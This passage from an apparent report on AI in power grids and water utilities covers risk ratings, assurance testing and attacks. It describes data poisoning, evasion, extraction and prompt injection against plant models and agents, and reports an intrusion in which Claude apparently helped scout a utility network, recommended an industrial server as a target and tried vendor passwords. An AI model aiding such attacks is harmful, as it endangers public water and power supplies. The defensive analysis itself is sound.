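The lack of known AI-caused accidents in power and water is only mildly reassuring, because AI still does little there that could cause one. *AI for the Grid*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 23% of grid operators used AI in daily operations such as load forecasting. Operators were sceptical about relying on it for critical decisions and preferred to use it for advice.

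AI's role in an accident may also go unrecognised. If an AI forecast is too low and customers lose power, the official explanation may be a shortage of reserves. An investigator would need records of the model's inputs and outputs to trace the outage to the forecast, and Wilden's reporting suggests that most utilities lack them.

### Which uses could do the most harm?

Engineers have few incidents to study, so they rely largely on judgement. Stewart and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory rated how bad the consequences would be if AI failed in different uses on the grid. Their criteria included the size and length of an outage, danger to people, damage to equipment and cost. The table shows the four uses they chose to illustrate the scale.

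| Use of AI | Consequence if it fails | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment failures | Lowest | The model learns to ignore unusual readings |
| Validating models and managing shared data | Moderate | Mislabelled data lead staff to accept a bad model |
| Locating faults | Moderate to high | The model puts faults in the wrong place and delays repairs |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Bad frequency data cause the system to split the grid unnecessarily |

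If a model misses a failing transformer, the grid loses one piece of equipment, which the N-1 criterion is meant to ensure the grid can withstand. But an autonomous controller can switch several pieces of equipment at once, and may do so when the grid is already under strain.

Fault location is higher on the list than one might expect for decision support. A wrong location can send a crew to dig in the wrong place, which is expensive but rarely a disaster. But Stewart and colleagues call fault location a precursor to grid control, and the same error would be more serious if software used the location to open breakers automatically.

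The ratings cover how severe each failure would be, but not how likely it is. They are based on a list of ways to attack AI systems, although some of the failures need no attacker. For example, technicians' honest mistakes can retrain a fault-location model to ignore certain warning signs. Stewart and colleagues add that a use with moderate consequences at one utility may have high consequences at another. The ratings are a reasonable guide to which uses need the most care, but a utility can't calculate its risk from them.

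### When is a small saving worth a rare disaster?

Calculating the risk also requires a probability. Suppose, in another invented example, that an AI tool saves $5 million a year but could cause a $10 billion blackout. The tool pays for itself only if the expected loss from blackouts is less than $5 million a year. The annual probability of it causing a blackout must therefore be below 0.0005 ($5 million ÷ $10 billion), or less than once in 2,000 years on average.

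The $10 billion figure is the top of the range for US losses in 2003. At the low end, $4 billion, the break-even point is once in 800 years. At either figure, a tool could work without a failure for an engineer's whole career and still be a bad investment.

The calculation doesn't account for who pays. The utility keeps the $5 million, while its customers bear most of the cost of a blackout. If a blackout would cost the utility itself only $500 million, the tool looks profitable to the utility as long as it causes less than one blackout a century. The calculation also leaves out deaths, unless someone assigns them a dollar value.

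It also leaves out the blackouts that the tool might prevent. A tool that caused one blackout every 2,000 years but prevented one every 1,000 would make the grid safer overall. This is a serious argument for AI in some uses. Stewart and colleagues rate the consequences of not using AI for fault detection as high, because outages could become larger and take longer to repair.

If a hundred utilities use the tool, each with exactly the break-even risk, there will be a blackout somewhere about every 20 years. Their combined savings over that time also come to $10 billion, so on average they still break even. But if they all use the same model, their failures may coincide, and a blackout is much worse when the neighbouring utilities that would normally help have lost power too.

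The biggest problem is that nobody knows how often the tool would cause a blackout. A few years without an accident aren't enough to tell whether the rate is once every 2,000 years or once every 200. At once every 200 years, the expected loss would be $50 million a year, ten times what the tool saves.

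## How does adding AI change what an attacker can do?

An attacker can deceive or corrupt a plant's AI model, break in through the software and network connections the model needs, or use AI to help carry out an attack. A plant that installs no AI avoids the first two risks, but an intruder can still ask a chatbot to explain the plant's pump controllers.

Attackers can use AI whether or not a plant does, so their use of it is a reason to worry about security but not a reason to keep AI out of the plant. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) and the US Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* programme both separate malicious use of AI from weaknesses in the AI that operators install. Treating the two as a single "AI risk" makes going without AI look safer than it is.

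### Attacks on the model

In the earlier dosing example, a storm fooled the model by accident. An attacker can try to produce the same error on purpose. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems*, a survey of 101 studies, distinguish poisoning, evasion and extraction. Language models add a fourth kind of attack, prompt injection. In the water works, they could look like this:

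- Data poisoning changes the records a model learns from. Suppose a model watches the tank for anything unusual, and someone slips recordings of an overfilling tank into its archive of normal days. The model learns that overfilling is normal, and stays silent when an intruder later floods the street.
- Misleading inputs, or evasion, leave the model alone and change what it sees. If the readings show slightly cleaner river water than there really is, a dosing model adds too little chlorine and people drink poorly disinfected water.
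- Extraction means questioning a model repeatedly to infer what it has learned, such as the hour when the tank usually runs lowest. This does no physical damage by itself, but it tells an attacker when closing a valve would leave the most homes dry.
- Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a supplier's manual. An assistant might then tell an operator that a faulty pump is safe to restart. An agent connected to the controls could restart the pump itself.

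When AI only advises an operator, the attacker also has to fool that person, which may not be hard during an emergency. Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which a grid assistant gives unsafe switching advice and other tools reuse the same false information. This delays containment, and an operator who checks one screen against another may find that they agree.

Some of these attacks also work without AI. If someone falsifies the tank's depth reading, an ordinary PLC will also open the valve at the wrong time. AI adds the most risk where it relies on inputs the old controls never used, such as weather feeds, archives and documents, or where it is easier to fool than the rule it replaced.

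### What happened when researchers tried it

Much of the research on water systems uses SWaT, a small working treatment plant built for experiments. It produces about five gallons of water a minute, and its records include dozens of staged attacks.

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) used those recordings to test 11 models that learn normal operation and flag departures from it. The imagined attacker knew roughly how the system worked and could tamper with its training data, but not with the running model or the data used to set its alarm threshold. The paper measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a model catches more attacks and falls as it raises more false alarms.

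The best model, a neural network that processes sequences of readings, scored 0.88 with clean data. Its score fell to 0.44 when the researchers added attack recordings labelled as normal, one for every hundred genuine records. Three models that compare each reading with its closest neighbours in the archive scored even lower, between 0.31 and 0.40. That makes sense, because an attack's closest neighbour may be a copy of the attack already in the archive. Adding modest random noise to normal records made little difference.

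Simpler models held up much better. One based on principal component analysis, which summarises how the readings usually vary together, started at 0.81 and never lost more than 0.045. But even with clean data it missed 31% of the attack readings, compared with 20% for the best model. A plant that chose it would detect attacks less reliably in normal operation, in exchange for protection against a poisoning that may never happen. The study didn't test any separate defence against poisoning.

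The experiment made the attack easier by providing a ready supply of attack recordings from the same plant, but it also helped the defender by keeping the data for setting the alarm threshold clean. The halved score is therefore good evidence that small amounts of bad data can matter, but not an estimate of what would happen at a real utility.

A single plant rarely has many recorded attacks to learn from, so plants have good reason to train a model together. In federated learning, each plant trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting model changes to a central server, which combines them. The server never receives the data, which protects commercial secrets but also hides any poisoning of that data.

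Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, using recordings from SWaT, a second physical test bed called WADI, and a simulated city network. For SWaT, they divided one plant's records among ten imaginary plants and gave the attacker control of three. The attacker knew the shared model and all the defensive checks. With ordinary averaging, detection of the attacks that the attacker wanted to hide fell by 11.7 percentage points, but the overall F1 score did not fall, so a utility that looked only at that score would not have noticed the problem.

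Their defence checks each plant's training data against physical rules. For a tank with straight sides, the rule is:

change in depth = (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ area of the tank

Suppose a tank has an area of 200 square metres, with 100 cubic metres of water an hour flowing in and 60 flowing out. Its depth should rise by 0.2 metres in an hour (40 ÷ 200). If a record shows it falling by 0.1 metres, either a meter is wrong or someone invented the record. The system excludes a plant from the training round if more than 1% of the records it submits fail checks like this one.

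On SWaT, this check used nine rules and recovered 78% of the lost detection across five ways of combining the plants' updates (95% confidence interval: 57% to 97%). It rejected no honest plant's data. But the nine rules caught only 20 of the 35 recorded attacks, and a smaller set of five caught 12. An attack can escape if it affects a part of the plant without meters or stays within normal variation. The same kind of check would therefore probably have caught some of the poisoned records in Ozbek and colleagues' experiment and missed others.

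The benefit was also specific to SWaT. On WADI, the basic poisoning attack did almost no harm even without the check, and in the simulated network the check did not exclude any attacker who replayed recorded attacks. On a test bed with a boiler and steam turbine, the software found only three weak rules and admitted everything. Nijsse and colleagues conclude that the method suits water and similar processes, so it may offer little to a power station.

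Physical checks are also weaker against an attacker who knows them. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) reports that physical limits offer "significant resistance" to attacks that ignore them, but it also develops a way to find attacks that obey them.

Grid forecasts can be harder to check against the laws of physics. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) considers an attacker who can query a demand-forecasting model but can't see inside it, and who changes some of its external inputs. If the resulting forecast is too low, a utility restoring power after an outage may reconnect more customers than a line can supply and cause another outage. The laws of physics wouldn't expose a false temperature input of 18 degrees on a day when it is really 30, but comparing it with data from a second weather service would.

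How much access the attacker has matters a lot in these studies. *HKD-ACPA* (2026), a study of attacks on power-grid detectors, notes that most existing methods assume the attacker either knows the model fully or can query it live repeatedly. It assumes, more realistically, that the attacker has only local measurements and the detector's past outputs. Someone with full access to a utility's software could probably do more damage by simpler means than by deceiving a model.

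### New connections and suppliers

AI products often need more network connections, which weaken the separation between control networks and the outside world. Crichton and colleagues point out that earlier connections let utility operators monitor and run equipment remotely, but also gave attackers new ways in.

Cloud hosting puts the model on another company's computers, so a utility that uses it depends on security it can't inspect. If a water utility sends a tank's readings to the model and automatically applies the set points it returns, someone who breaks into the cloud company's systems may be able to change the water level without attacking the utility itself.

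Remote access lets a vendor's engineers maintain the product, but anyone who steals their password gets the same access. Owners may not know this access exists. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint warning from the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, says owners who use outside contractors may not realise that their controllers are exposed.

When plants pool their data, poisoned data from one can corrupt the model they all use, even if their networks aren't connected. A shared AI supply chain can also expose many plants to a single attack. Thapa and colleagues define this supply chain as everything needed to build and run a system, including its data, model, software libraries, cloud services and updates. If 50 utilities install the same model, one compromised update could reach all 50. Running the model entirely on site doesn't prevent this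 if the utility accepts the updates.

One remedy is to let data leave the plant but not enter it. A one-way gateway enforces this in hardware, for example with a light transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other. The five agencies recommend such gateways, where appropriate, for connections to the historian. The plant can then send readings to a cloud model that forecasts demand, and an intruder in the cloud cannot reach the plant through the gateway.

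That removes one route but leaves several others. The intruder can still steal the exported readings and learn when the tank runs low. Someone also has to bring in model updates another way, such as on a memory stick. And if a corrupted model recommends 1.8 metres instead of 3.8 and the operator types it in, the gateway can't block the wrong value.

The arrangement also works much better for forecasting than for active control, so the safest kind of connection is available mainly for the uses that were already least dangerous. A cloud model can't open a valve through a gateway that lets nothing in. To use AI for control, the utility must either run the model inside the plant or allow traffic in both directions.

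### Attackers who use AI themselves

For years, the obscurity of industrial equipment gave it some protection. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the expertise and effort needed to attack such equipment often discouraged hackers. AI can now supply much of that expertise.

The best-documented case is an intrusion at the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. It was part of a campaign against Mexican government organisations from December 2025 to February 2026. The security company Gambit recovered the intruder's files, and Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyses more than 350 of them, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. The intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data. One program had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, all based on publicly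 known techniques.

The intruder broke into the utility's office network in January 2026, apparently with no plan to attack industrial equipment. While exploring the network, Claude found a server that linked it to the industrial systems, recognised the server's importance without being told, and recommended it as a target. Claude then read the vendor's documentation and tried many likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had reached the industrial systems.

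The case is alarming because only an ordinary login kept someone who showed no real knowledge of industrial systems out of a water utility's monitoring and control platform. It is also reassuring, because the login worked and Dragos found that the AI brought no new industrial technique. Because Dragos has a commercial interest, that finding is more convincing than its advice to buy better detection. The attack, as Dragos describes it, did not require the utility to use AI itself.

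In August 2026, US agencies jointly warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts that pose as monitoring tools and can read and change the memory of Siemens PLCs. The agencies judged that this was probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. The PLC models at risk include some safety controllers.

Other attacks were already disrupting water supplies. Some utilities had to issue boil-water notices or operate by hand, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. NewsRadio 1360 KKTX's *FBI Warns Hackers Target U.S. Water Supply Systems* (2026) reports that by November the attacks had reached at least seven states and caused some pressure loss and flooding. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) links the AI-written scripts to a type of device central to the water attacks. It also relays a newspaper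 report of a break-in at a British power plant.

| Case | Evidence that attackers used AI | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Strong: recovered scripts and other files | Office network compromised, OT apparently not reached |
| Siemens controllers in the US, August 2026 | Statement by five agencies | Reconnaissance and preparation |
| US water systems, July to November 2026 | Indirect: scripts aimed at similar equipment | Pressure loss, flooding, boil-water notices |
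| British power plant, reported August 2026 | None published | Four-day shutdown, no effect on wider supply |

The incidents with the strongest evidence of AI use had the mildest physical effects. That may be because AI has not yet made much difference to the damage, or because investigators rarely recover an attacker's files. Nobody has shown that the floods and pressure losses required AI. The experts Sabin interviewed in August said that AI reduces the time and expertise hackers need but does not fundamentally change how they break in. Attackers once had to obtain a controller or study its manuals before they could target it.

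AI models are quickly getting better at planning attacks on industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports a test in which the security company Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to construct complete attack plans. Three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32%, and the best foreign model with downloadable weights succeeded in 36%.

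The tests involved only planning, with no working plant. In a real attack, equipment may differ from its documentation, and defenders may notice the intruder. But Frenos used a fairly simple setup and thinks better tools could have raised the scores. Even a failed attack can do harm, because industrial equipment may react badly to unexpected traffic.

### The case for AI in defence

If attackers can work faster, defenders need to notice them sooner. Crichton and colleagues trace the use of AI for scanning security logs back to the 1990s. Traditional tools look for the signatures of known attacks, whereas a model that has learned normal behaviour can flag something nobody has seen before, which is useful against scripts that an AI rewrites every few hours.

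In *How AI protects critical infrastructure from emerging global threats*, Villadiego argues that small utilities need AI defenses most. They have few security staff and often can't install modern protection on a water valve or a computer running Windows XP. AI can instead watch the network traffic between devices. Villadiego runs a company that sells network security, and goes too far in calling AI the "only practical way" to cope. The five agencies' advice on the Siemens threat begins with listing the controllers, patching them and taking them off the internet, none of which requires AI.

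Monitoring still makes sense because old equipment is hard to protect in other ways, but false alarms could overwhelm the small teams it is meant to help. The detector that Nijsse and colleagues tested raises an alarm when a reading looks stranger than 99.5% of normal ones. With one reading every five seconds, or 17,280 a day, that means about 86 false alarms a day at a plant where nothing is wrong. Many would come in clusters, leaving fewer separate incidents to investigate, but a technician working alone could soon start ignoring the alarms.

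A detector that receives a one-way copy of the traffic and only alerts people adds little risk. If someone poisons it, the plant loses only the warnings the detector would have added, although staff who trust it may have stopped looking for themselves. Villadiego also wants AI to cut harmful connections automatically. That could stop an intruder within seconds, but a false alarm could disconnect the control room from its pumps, and an attacker who learned what triggers the system could cause that on purpose.

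## Why is it hard to show that an AI system is reliable enough?

Before software may disconnect a pump or open a valve on its own, its owner needs assurance, meaning enough evidence and argument to justify relying on it for that use. When failures must be very rare, as with the tool in the earlier blackout example, a few years without an accident aren't enough evidence.

Conventional software has this problem too. Engineers partly get around it with evidence about how they designed the software, but much of that evidence isn't available when a model learns its behaviour from data.

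### From a written rule to tested code

Take a small program that closes the inlet of the tank on the hill when the water gets too deep. Engineers would justify it in four steps:

- They write down the requirement, for example that the inlet must close within 5 seconds when the depth reaches 3.9 metres.
- They link each requirement to the code that carries it out, and each piece of code back to a requirement.
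- Someone else reviews the code for mistakes, such as forgetting what to do if the sensor sends no reading.
- They test it at 3.89, 3.90 and 3.91 metres and with a dead sensor, first on a bench and then on the real valve.

Carmakers follow a similar pattern. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 requires written software safety requirements, checks on each unit of software and tests of the assembled whole (Salako and Muhammad, 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*).

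The first three steps make the fourth much more informative. Anyone who has read the rule knows that nothing special happens between 2.0 and 3.8 metres, so a few tests around 3.9 metres can check much of the system's behaviour.

The AI model that sets the chlorine dose runs on ordinary software, and that software can go through all four steps. But the model's behaviour comes from thousands of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. No weight means "raise the dose after a storm", so engineers can't trace that requirement to anything, and a reviewer learns very little from reading the weights. For this reason, *AI and Critical Systems*, by Laplante, Milojicic and colleagues, describes the trained result as a black box.

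Engineers can easily write some requirements for a learned model, such as "never add more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre". They can't write a complete rule for recognising water that needs more chlorine, and if they could, they might not need a model. The training data takes the place of that rule, so the correct behaviour is left unspecified for any kind of storm missing from the data. What software is "intended to do" always remains partly informal, as *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a chapter on the software part of IEC 61508, points out, but the informal part is much bigger with a learned model.

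Testing an AI system is still useful, but each test shows less than it would for a conventional system. An AI system that chooses the right chemical dose for two samples of river water may still choose the wrong one for a sample in between. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) concludes that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, which makes evidence from operation more important.

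### How much testing would be enough?

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a maximum rate of dangerous failure. For a function that runs continuously or has to act more than once a year, SIL 1 allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, according to a table from the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs. Each higher level is ten times stricter.

If a controller fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ per hour, its probability of running for T hours without a failure is

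e^(−λT)

A tester wants a run long enough that a controller at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through it. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for T gives

T = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ, or about 3 ÷ λ

The SIL 3 limit is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or one in 10 million hours. Showing that a controller meets this limit would take 30 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. That is about 3,400 years for one controller, or 3.4 years for 1,000 identical ones running at the same time.

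| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free time to show the upper limit is met, one unit | The same, 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years | 12 days |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years | 4 months |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years | 34 years |

Statisticians call this 95% confidence, which means that a controller worse than the limit would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that the controller has a 95% probability of being good enough.

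Even a controller with half the permitted failure rate would have a 78% chance of failing the test, because one failure in the 30 million hours is enough. Testers can allow some failures if they run a longer test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula for the number of randomly chosen test cases needed. If the limit is one failure in 10,000 cases and the true rate is half that, testers would need about 77,000 cases, compared with 30,000 if none fails.

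Emergency systems that rarely have to act are easier to test. At SIL 3, the chance of failure each time they are needed can be at most one in 1,000. About 3,000 successful responses in a row would show this with 95% confidence, and a test rig could produce them in weeks. But the tests would have to resemble real emergencies, including ones the plant has never had.

### What retraining and drift do to the evidence

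The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant, test conditions represent real use, and the software doesn't change. These assumptions are all harder to justify for AI models.

If 1,000 water works use the same dosing model and the vendor retrains it every month, each version runs for only about 730,000 hours in total. Even with no failures, those hours support an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 range and 40 times too high for SIL 3. The count of operating hours restarts from zero with each new version unless someone can show that the old evidence still applies.

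Freezing the model avoids this but leaves it exposed to drift. Suppose it gets the dose wrong in one hour in a million in dry weather and one in 100 during storms. If storms take up 1% of the time, the overall rate is about one in 10,000. If climate change raises that share to 3%, the error rate triples even though the software hasn't changed. *CUBICS* (2026) therefore estimates failure probabilities separately for different situations. That makes it easier to see how a change in the weather will affect the overall rate, although an operator still needs enough data from each kind of weather.

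Testing many units at once can also cover less variety than it seems to. If a severe storm hits each site independently once in 20 years, there will be about 170 storm hits across 1,000 sites in 3.4 years. If all the sites are in the same river valley, there will probably be none. Similarly, a controller that makes a decision every second makes 3,600 in an hour, but they are nearly identical and don't count as 3,600 separate tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops a cautious statistical method for such cases.

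Someone also has to recognise each failure and record what kind it was. Salako and Muhammad show that if logs record that a safety monitor made an error, but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger, analysts can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. A protective relay, for example, can disconnect a healthy line or fail to disconnect a faulty one, and the consequences can be very different.

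Sometimes nobody can observe whether an AI model's decision was right. If the model disconnects a line and nothing bad happens, the line may have been about to fail or may have been healthy. An analyst then has to simulate what would have happened without the disconnection, and the result depends on the simulation.

### The 1993 case against relying on tests

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing could never show the reliability that some critical systems need. Both were about conventional software.

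*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, uses the example of an aircraft system with a permitted probability of failure of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

The first of two possible shortcuts they examined is to fix each bug that testing reveals, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the line. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six fixes. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

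The second shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the software and let them vote. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. If the true rate of joint failures were one in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. An operator who lets three AI models vote could make the same mistake, especially if all three were trained on data from the same dry years.

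Butler and Finelli also found that software needs fewer test cases if it makes few decisions, an exception that matters for power and water. If a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from a million years to 1.3. A model that plans tomorrow's power supply makes decisions at about this rate. But 1.3 years of such tests would require data for more than 400 million different days, and ten years of records contain only 3,650, so nearly all of the days would have to come from a simulator.

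Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some time without failure should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failure. By this reasoning, the observer would have to watch a billion hours without failure before giving the program an even chance of another billion.

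Anyone who expects more than that needs other reasons, and Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual ones. A developer's good record helps only a little. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, an observer with no other information should give the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. Combining several kinds of evidence supports somewhat stronger claims, but in their view these still fall far short of the strictest requirements.

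*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) returns to the subject and rejects the reading that the argument sets a fixed limit for all software, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The paper argues that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging each answer now mattered more. It also calls it "astonishing" that experts still didn't agree on what following the practices for a given SIL proves about the finished product. A certificate that a developer followed the right process is therefore weaker evidence than the hourly rates in the table might suggest.

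### Can earlier evidence shorten the test?

Strong evidence gathered before a test can reduce the number of failure-free hours needed. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a controller fails only once in a billion hours, and allows a 10% chance that its failure rate is just over the SIL 3 limit of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. The controller then runs for 7.5 million hours without a failure. The probability of such a run is 99% for a good controller and 47% for a bad one. Multiplying these by the engineer's starting probabilities gives 89% and 4.7%, so the chance that the controller is bad is now about 5% (4.7 ÷ 93.7). The engineer is now 95% sure that the controller meets the limit, after a quarter of the 30 million hours that would be needed without the earlier evidence.

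This is a simple case of conservative Bayesian inference, a method that Zhao and colleagues used for self-driving cars in 2020. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, and the method finds the worst conclusion compatible with them. Under the simple formula, a car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The figure falls to 69 million if the assessor has 90% prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and rises to 476 million if that confidence is only 10%.

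Pessimistic starting beliefs help avoid overestimating a system's reliability. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that standard "neutral" starting beliefs can contain unjustified assumptions that make the reliability estimate dangerously optimistic when failures are rare.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that an operator could get the 90% confidence from a simple backup without machine learning, which engineers can check in the usual way. That makes sense, but the confidence then comes mainly from the part of the system that isn't AI.

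Updates reduce the advantage. In the same study, the old version of the car has already driven 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs it to drive another 19 million miles. An assessor who is 80% sure needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) likewise finds that old evidence can help a lot, depending on how strong the case is that the change did no harm. With conventional software, engineers can often point to the lines they changed. Retraining can change every weight in a model, so it is much harder to be 99% sure that the new version is no worse.

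Real systems can evidently be much safer than tests can show. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, supposes that tests could show only that each critical aircraft system fails catastrophically no more than once in 10,000 hours. If the systems really failed that often, there would be about 500,000 fatal airliner accidents a year. The actual number was around 40 from all causes.

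Bishop's explanation is that most failures don't cause accidents, and that engineers fix faults after the first few failures. The expected number of accidents over the life of a fleet is then at most

number of dangerous faults × chance that a failure causes an accident ÷ chance that a failure leads to a successful fix

One fault with a 0.1% chance of causing an accident and a 10% chance of being fixed gives an expected 0.01 accidents, provided nobody uses the system while engineers work on the fix. Bishop acknowledges that early users may face a higher risk and that regulators didn't accept this kind of argument.

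Bishop's argument is weaker for AI because it assumes that repairs introduce no new faults. After the dosing model gets doses wrong during a storm, its developers can add data from that storm to the training data, but retraining may also change the doses for ordinary days. The argument also requires most failures to be harmless, so it suits a model that sometimes flags the wrong pump for repair better than one whose first serious error could black out a region.

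### What a proof about a neural network covers

Testing checks one input at a time, while formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range, even if there are infinitely many. This is possible for neural networks because a trained network is a long formula.

A very small invented example can show how. Two power lines supply a town, and each can carry 100 megawatts (MW). If one disconnects, the other has to carry everything, so the supply is secure only if the two flows, a and b, add up to no more than 100. A network has learned to judge this from past data. It has two artificial neurons, each of which outputs zero whenever its sum is negative:

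- first neuron = a + b − 90, or zero if that is negative
- second neuron = a − b − 40, or zero if that is negative
- score = 5 − first neuron + half of second neuron

A positive score means "secure". The property to prove is that the score is never positive when the total is above 100 MW.

If a exceeds b by no more than 40 MW, the second neuron outputs zero. If the total is also above 100, the first neuron outputs more than 10, so the score is below −5. This proves the property for every such pair of flows without testing any of them.

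The property is false outside that range. If a is 100 and b is 10, the first neuron outputs 20, the second outputs 50, and the score is 5 − 20 + 25 = 10. The network classifies the supply as secure, although losing either line would leave the other to carry 110 MW. If the two flows were always similar in past data, ordinary tests on that data would never have revealed the error. A verification tool can find such a counterexample automatically, so it is useful even when the proof fails.

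The main practical difficulty is the size of the network. Each neuron of this kind is either at zero or above it, so two neurons give four cases to check and fifty give about a quadrillion (10¹⁵). Tools avoid checking every case by calculating rough upper and lower limits on the output, and they split the problem into cases only where those limits are too loose. Whether a tool succeeds also depends on the range of inputs it has to cover. It may succeed with a large network over a narrow range and run out of time on a smaller one over a wide range.

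Mathematical proofs of safety are most promising for small neural networks with a few measured inputs and a clear limit on the output. A language model that advises operators is harder to verify, both because it is large and because nobody knows how to write "the advice is safe" as a formula.

A correct proof can still fail to protect the town. Suppose hot weather reduces what each line can carry to 85 MW. If the total flow is 88 MW and the two lines carry similar amounts, both neurons output zero and the score is 5, or "secure". But if one line then disconnects, the other has to carry all 88 MW and overloads. The proof doesn't apply here because it assumed that each line could carry 100 MW. A faulty meter would cause the same problem by giving the network the wrong flows.

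Littlewood and Strigini made this point about conventional software in 1993. A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. A bridge builder can allow for errors in the description by making the beams thicker, but software often has no equivalent safety margin. The engineers in this example could add one by requiring a negative score whenever the total is above 80 MW, but the system would then give false warnings on days when the lines could have carried the load.

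### Simulated plants, rare events and explanations

Operators can rarely experiment on a working plant. Thapa and colleagues note that infrastructure runs continuously, allows only short test periods and uses vendors' black-box models, whereas much AI-security research assumes controlled tests and models that researchers can inspect. Simulation is therefore the main way to see how an AI controller behaves in an emergency.

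Simulation can supply far more experience than real-world operation. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously on real roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. The real miles were less than a tenth of the 275 million in the earlier calculation, and the simulated miles were more than 36 times that number. Simulated miles are useful as evidence only to the extent that the simulator matches real roads, and a later paper, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025), finds no rigorous way to turn that match into a measure of risk. In the power sector, the simulation errors of around 10% mentioned earlier would exceed the reserve in the blackout example.

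Testers can save time by concentrating on rare, dangerous conditions. Suppose a certain kind of storm comes once in 1,000 days. Ten thousand randomly chosen days would include only about ten such storms, but a tester can simulate 10,000 of them. If the model gets the dose wrong in 20 of those simulations, or 0.2%, multiplying by the one-in-1,000 chance of a storm gives two failures per million days. A test of 10,000 random days would almost certainly have missed these failures.

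The answer is only as accurate as the figure for storms. If storms really come once in 200 days, the risk is five times higher. The method also leaves out dangers that the tester didn't think of, such as a chemical spill upstream.

According to the 2025 paper, finding many faults doesn't necessarily make a system much safer. Some faults in big IBM systems would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years, and fixing many of these may help less than fixing a few that each cause a failure every five years. Testing in ordinary conditions tends to find the common faults first. Neither this kind of testing nor a deliberate search for faults is always better, so an operator would want both.

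Explanation methods are meant to show why a model gave a particular answer, for instance by estimating how much each input affected it. Laplante and colleagues argue that AI in critical systems must give explainable results and should detect when its confidence is too low to make a decision. They don't test whether explanations make such systems safer.

Explanations of a model's outputs can help engineers find some mistakes. If an explanation shows that the chlorine dose set by the model depends mostly on the day of the week, the engineers have probably found a fault in the training data. But an explanation may be a simplified approximation of the model, and therefore wrong. Even a hundred sensible explanations of what the model did on dry days reveal little about how it will behave in the next storm. Explanations are therefore more useful for finding faults than for showing that a model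 fails less than once in 10 million hours.

### Are people and older controls held to the same standard?

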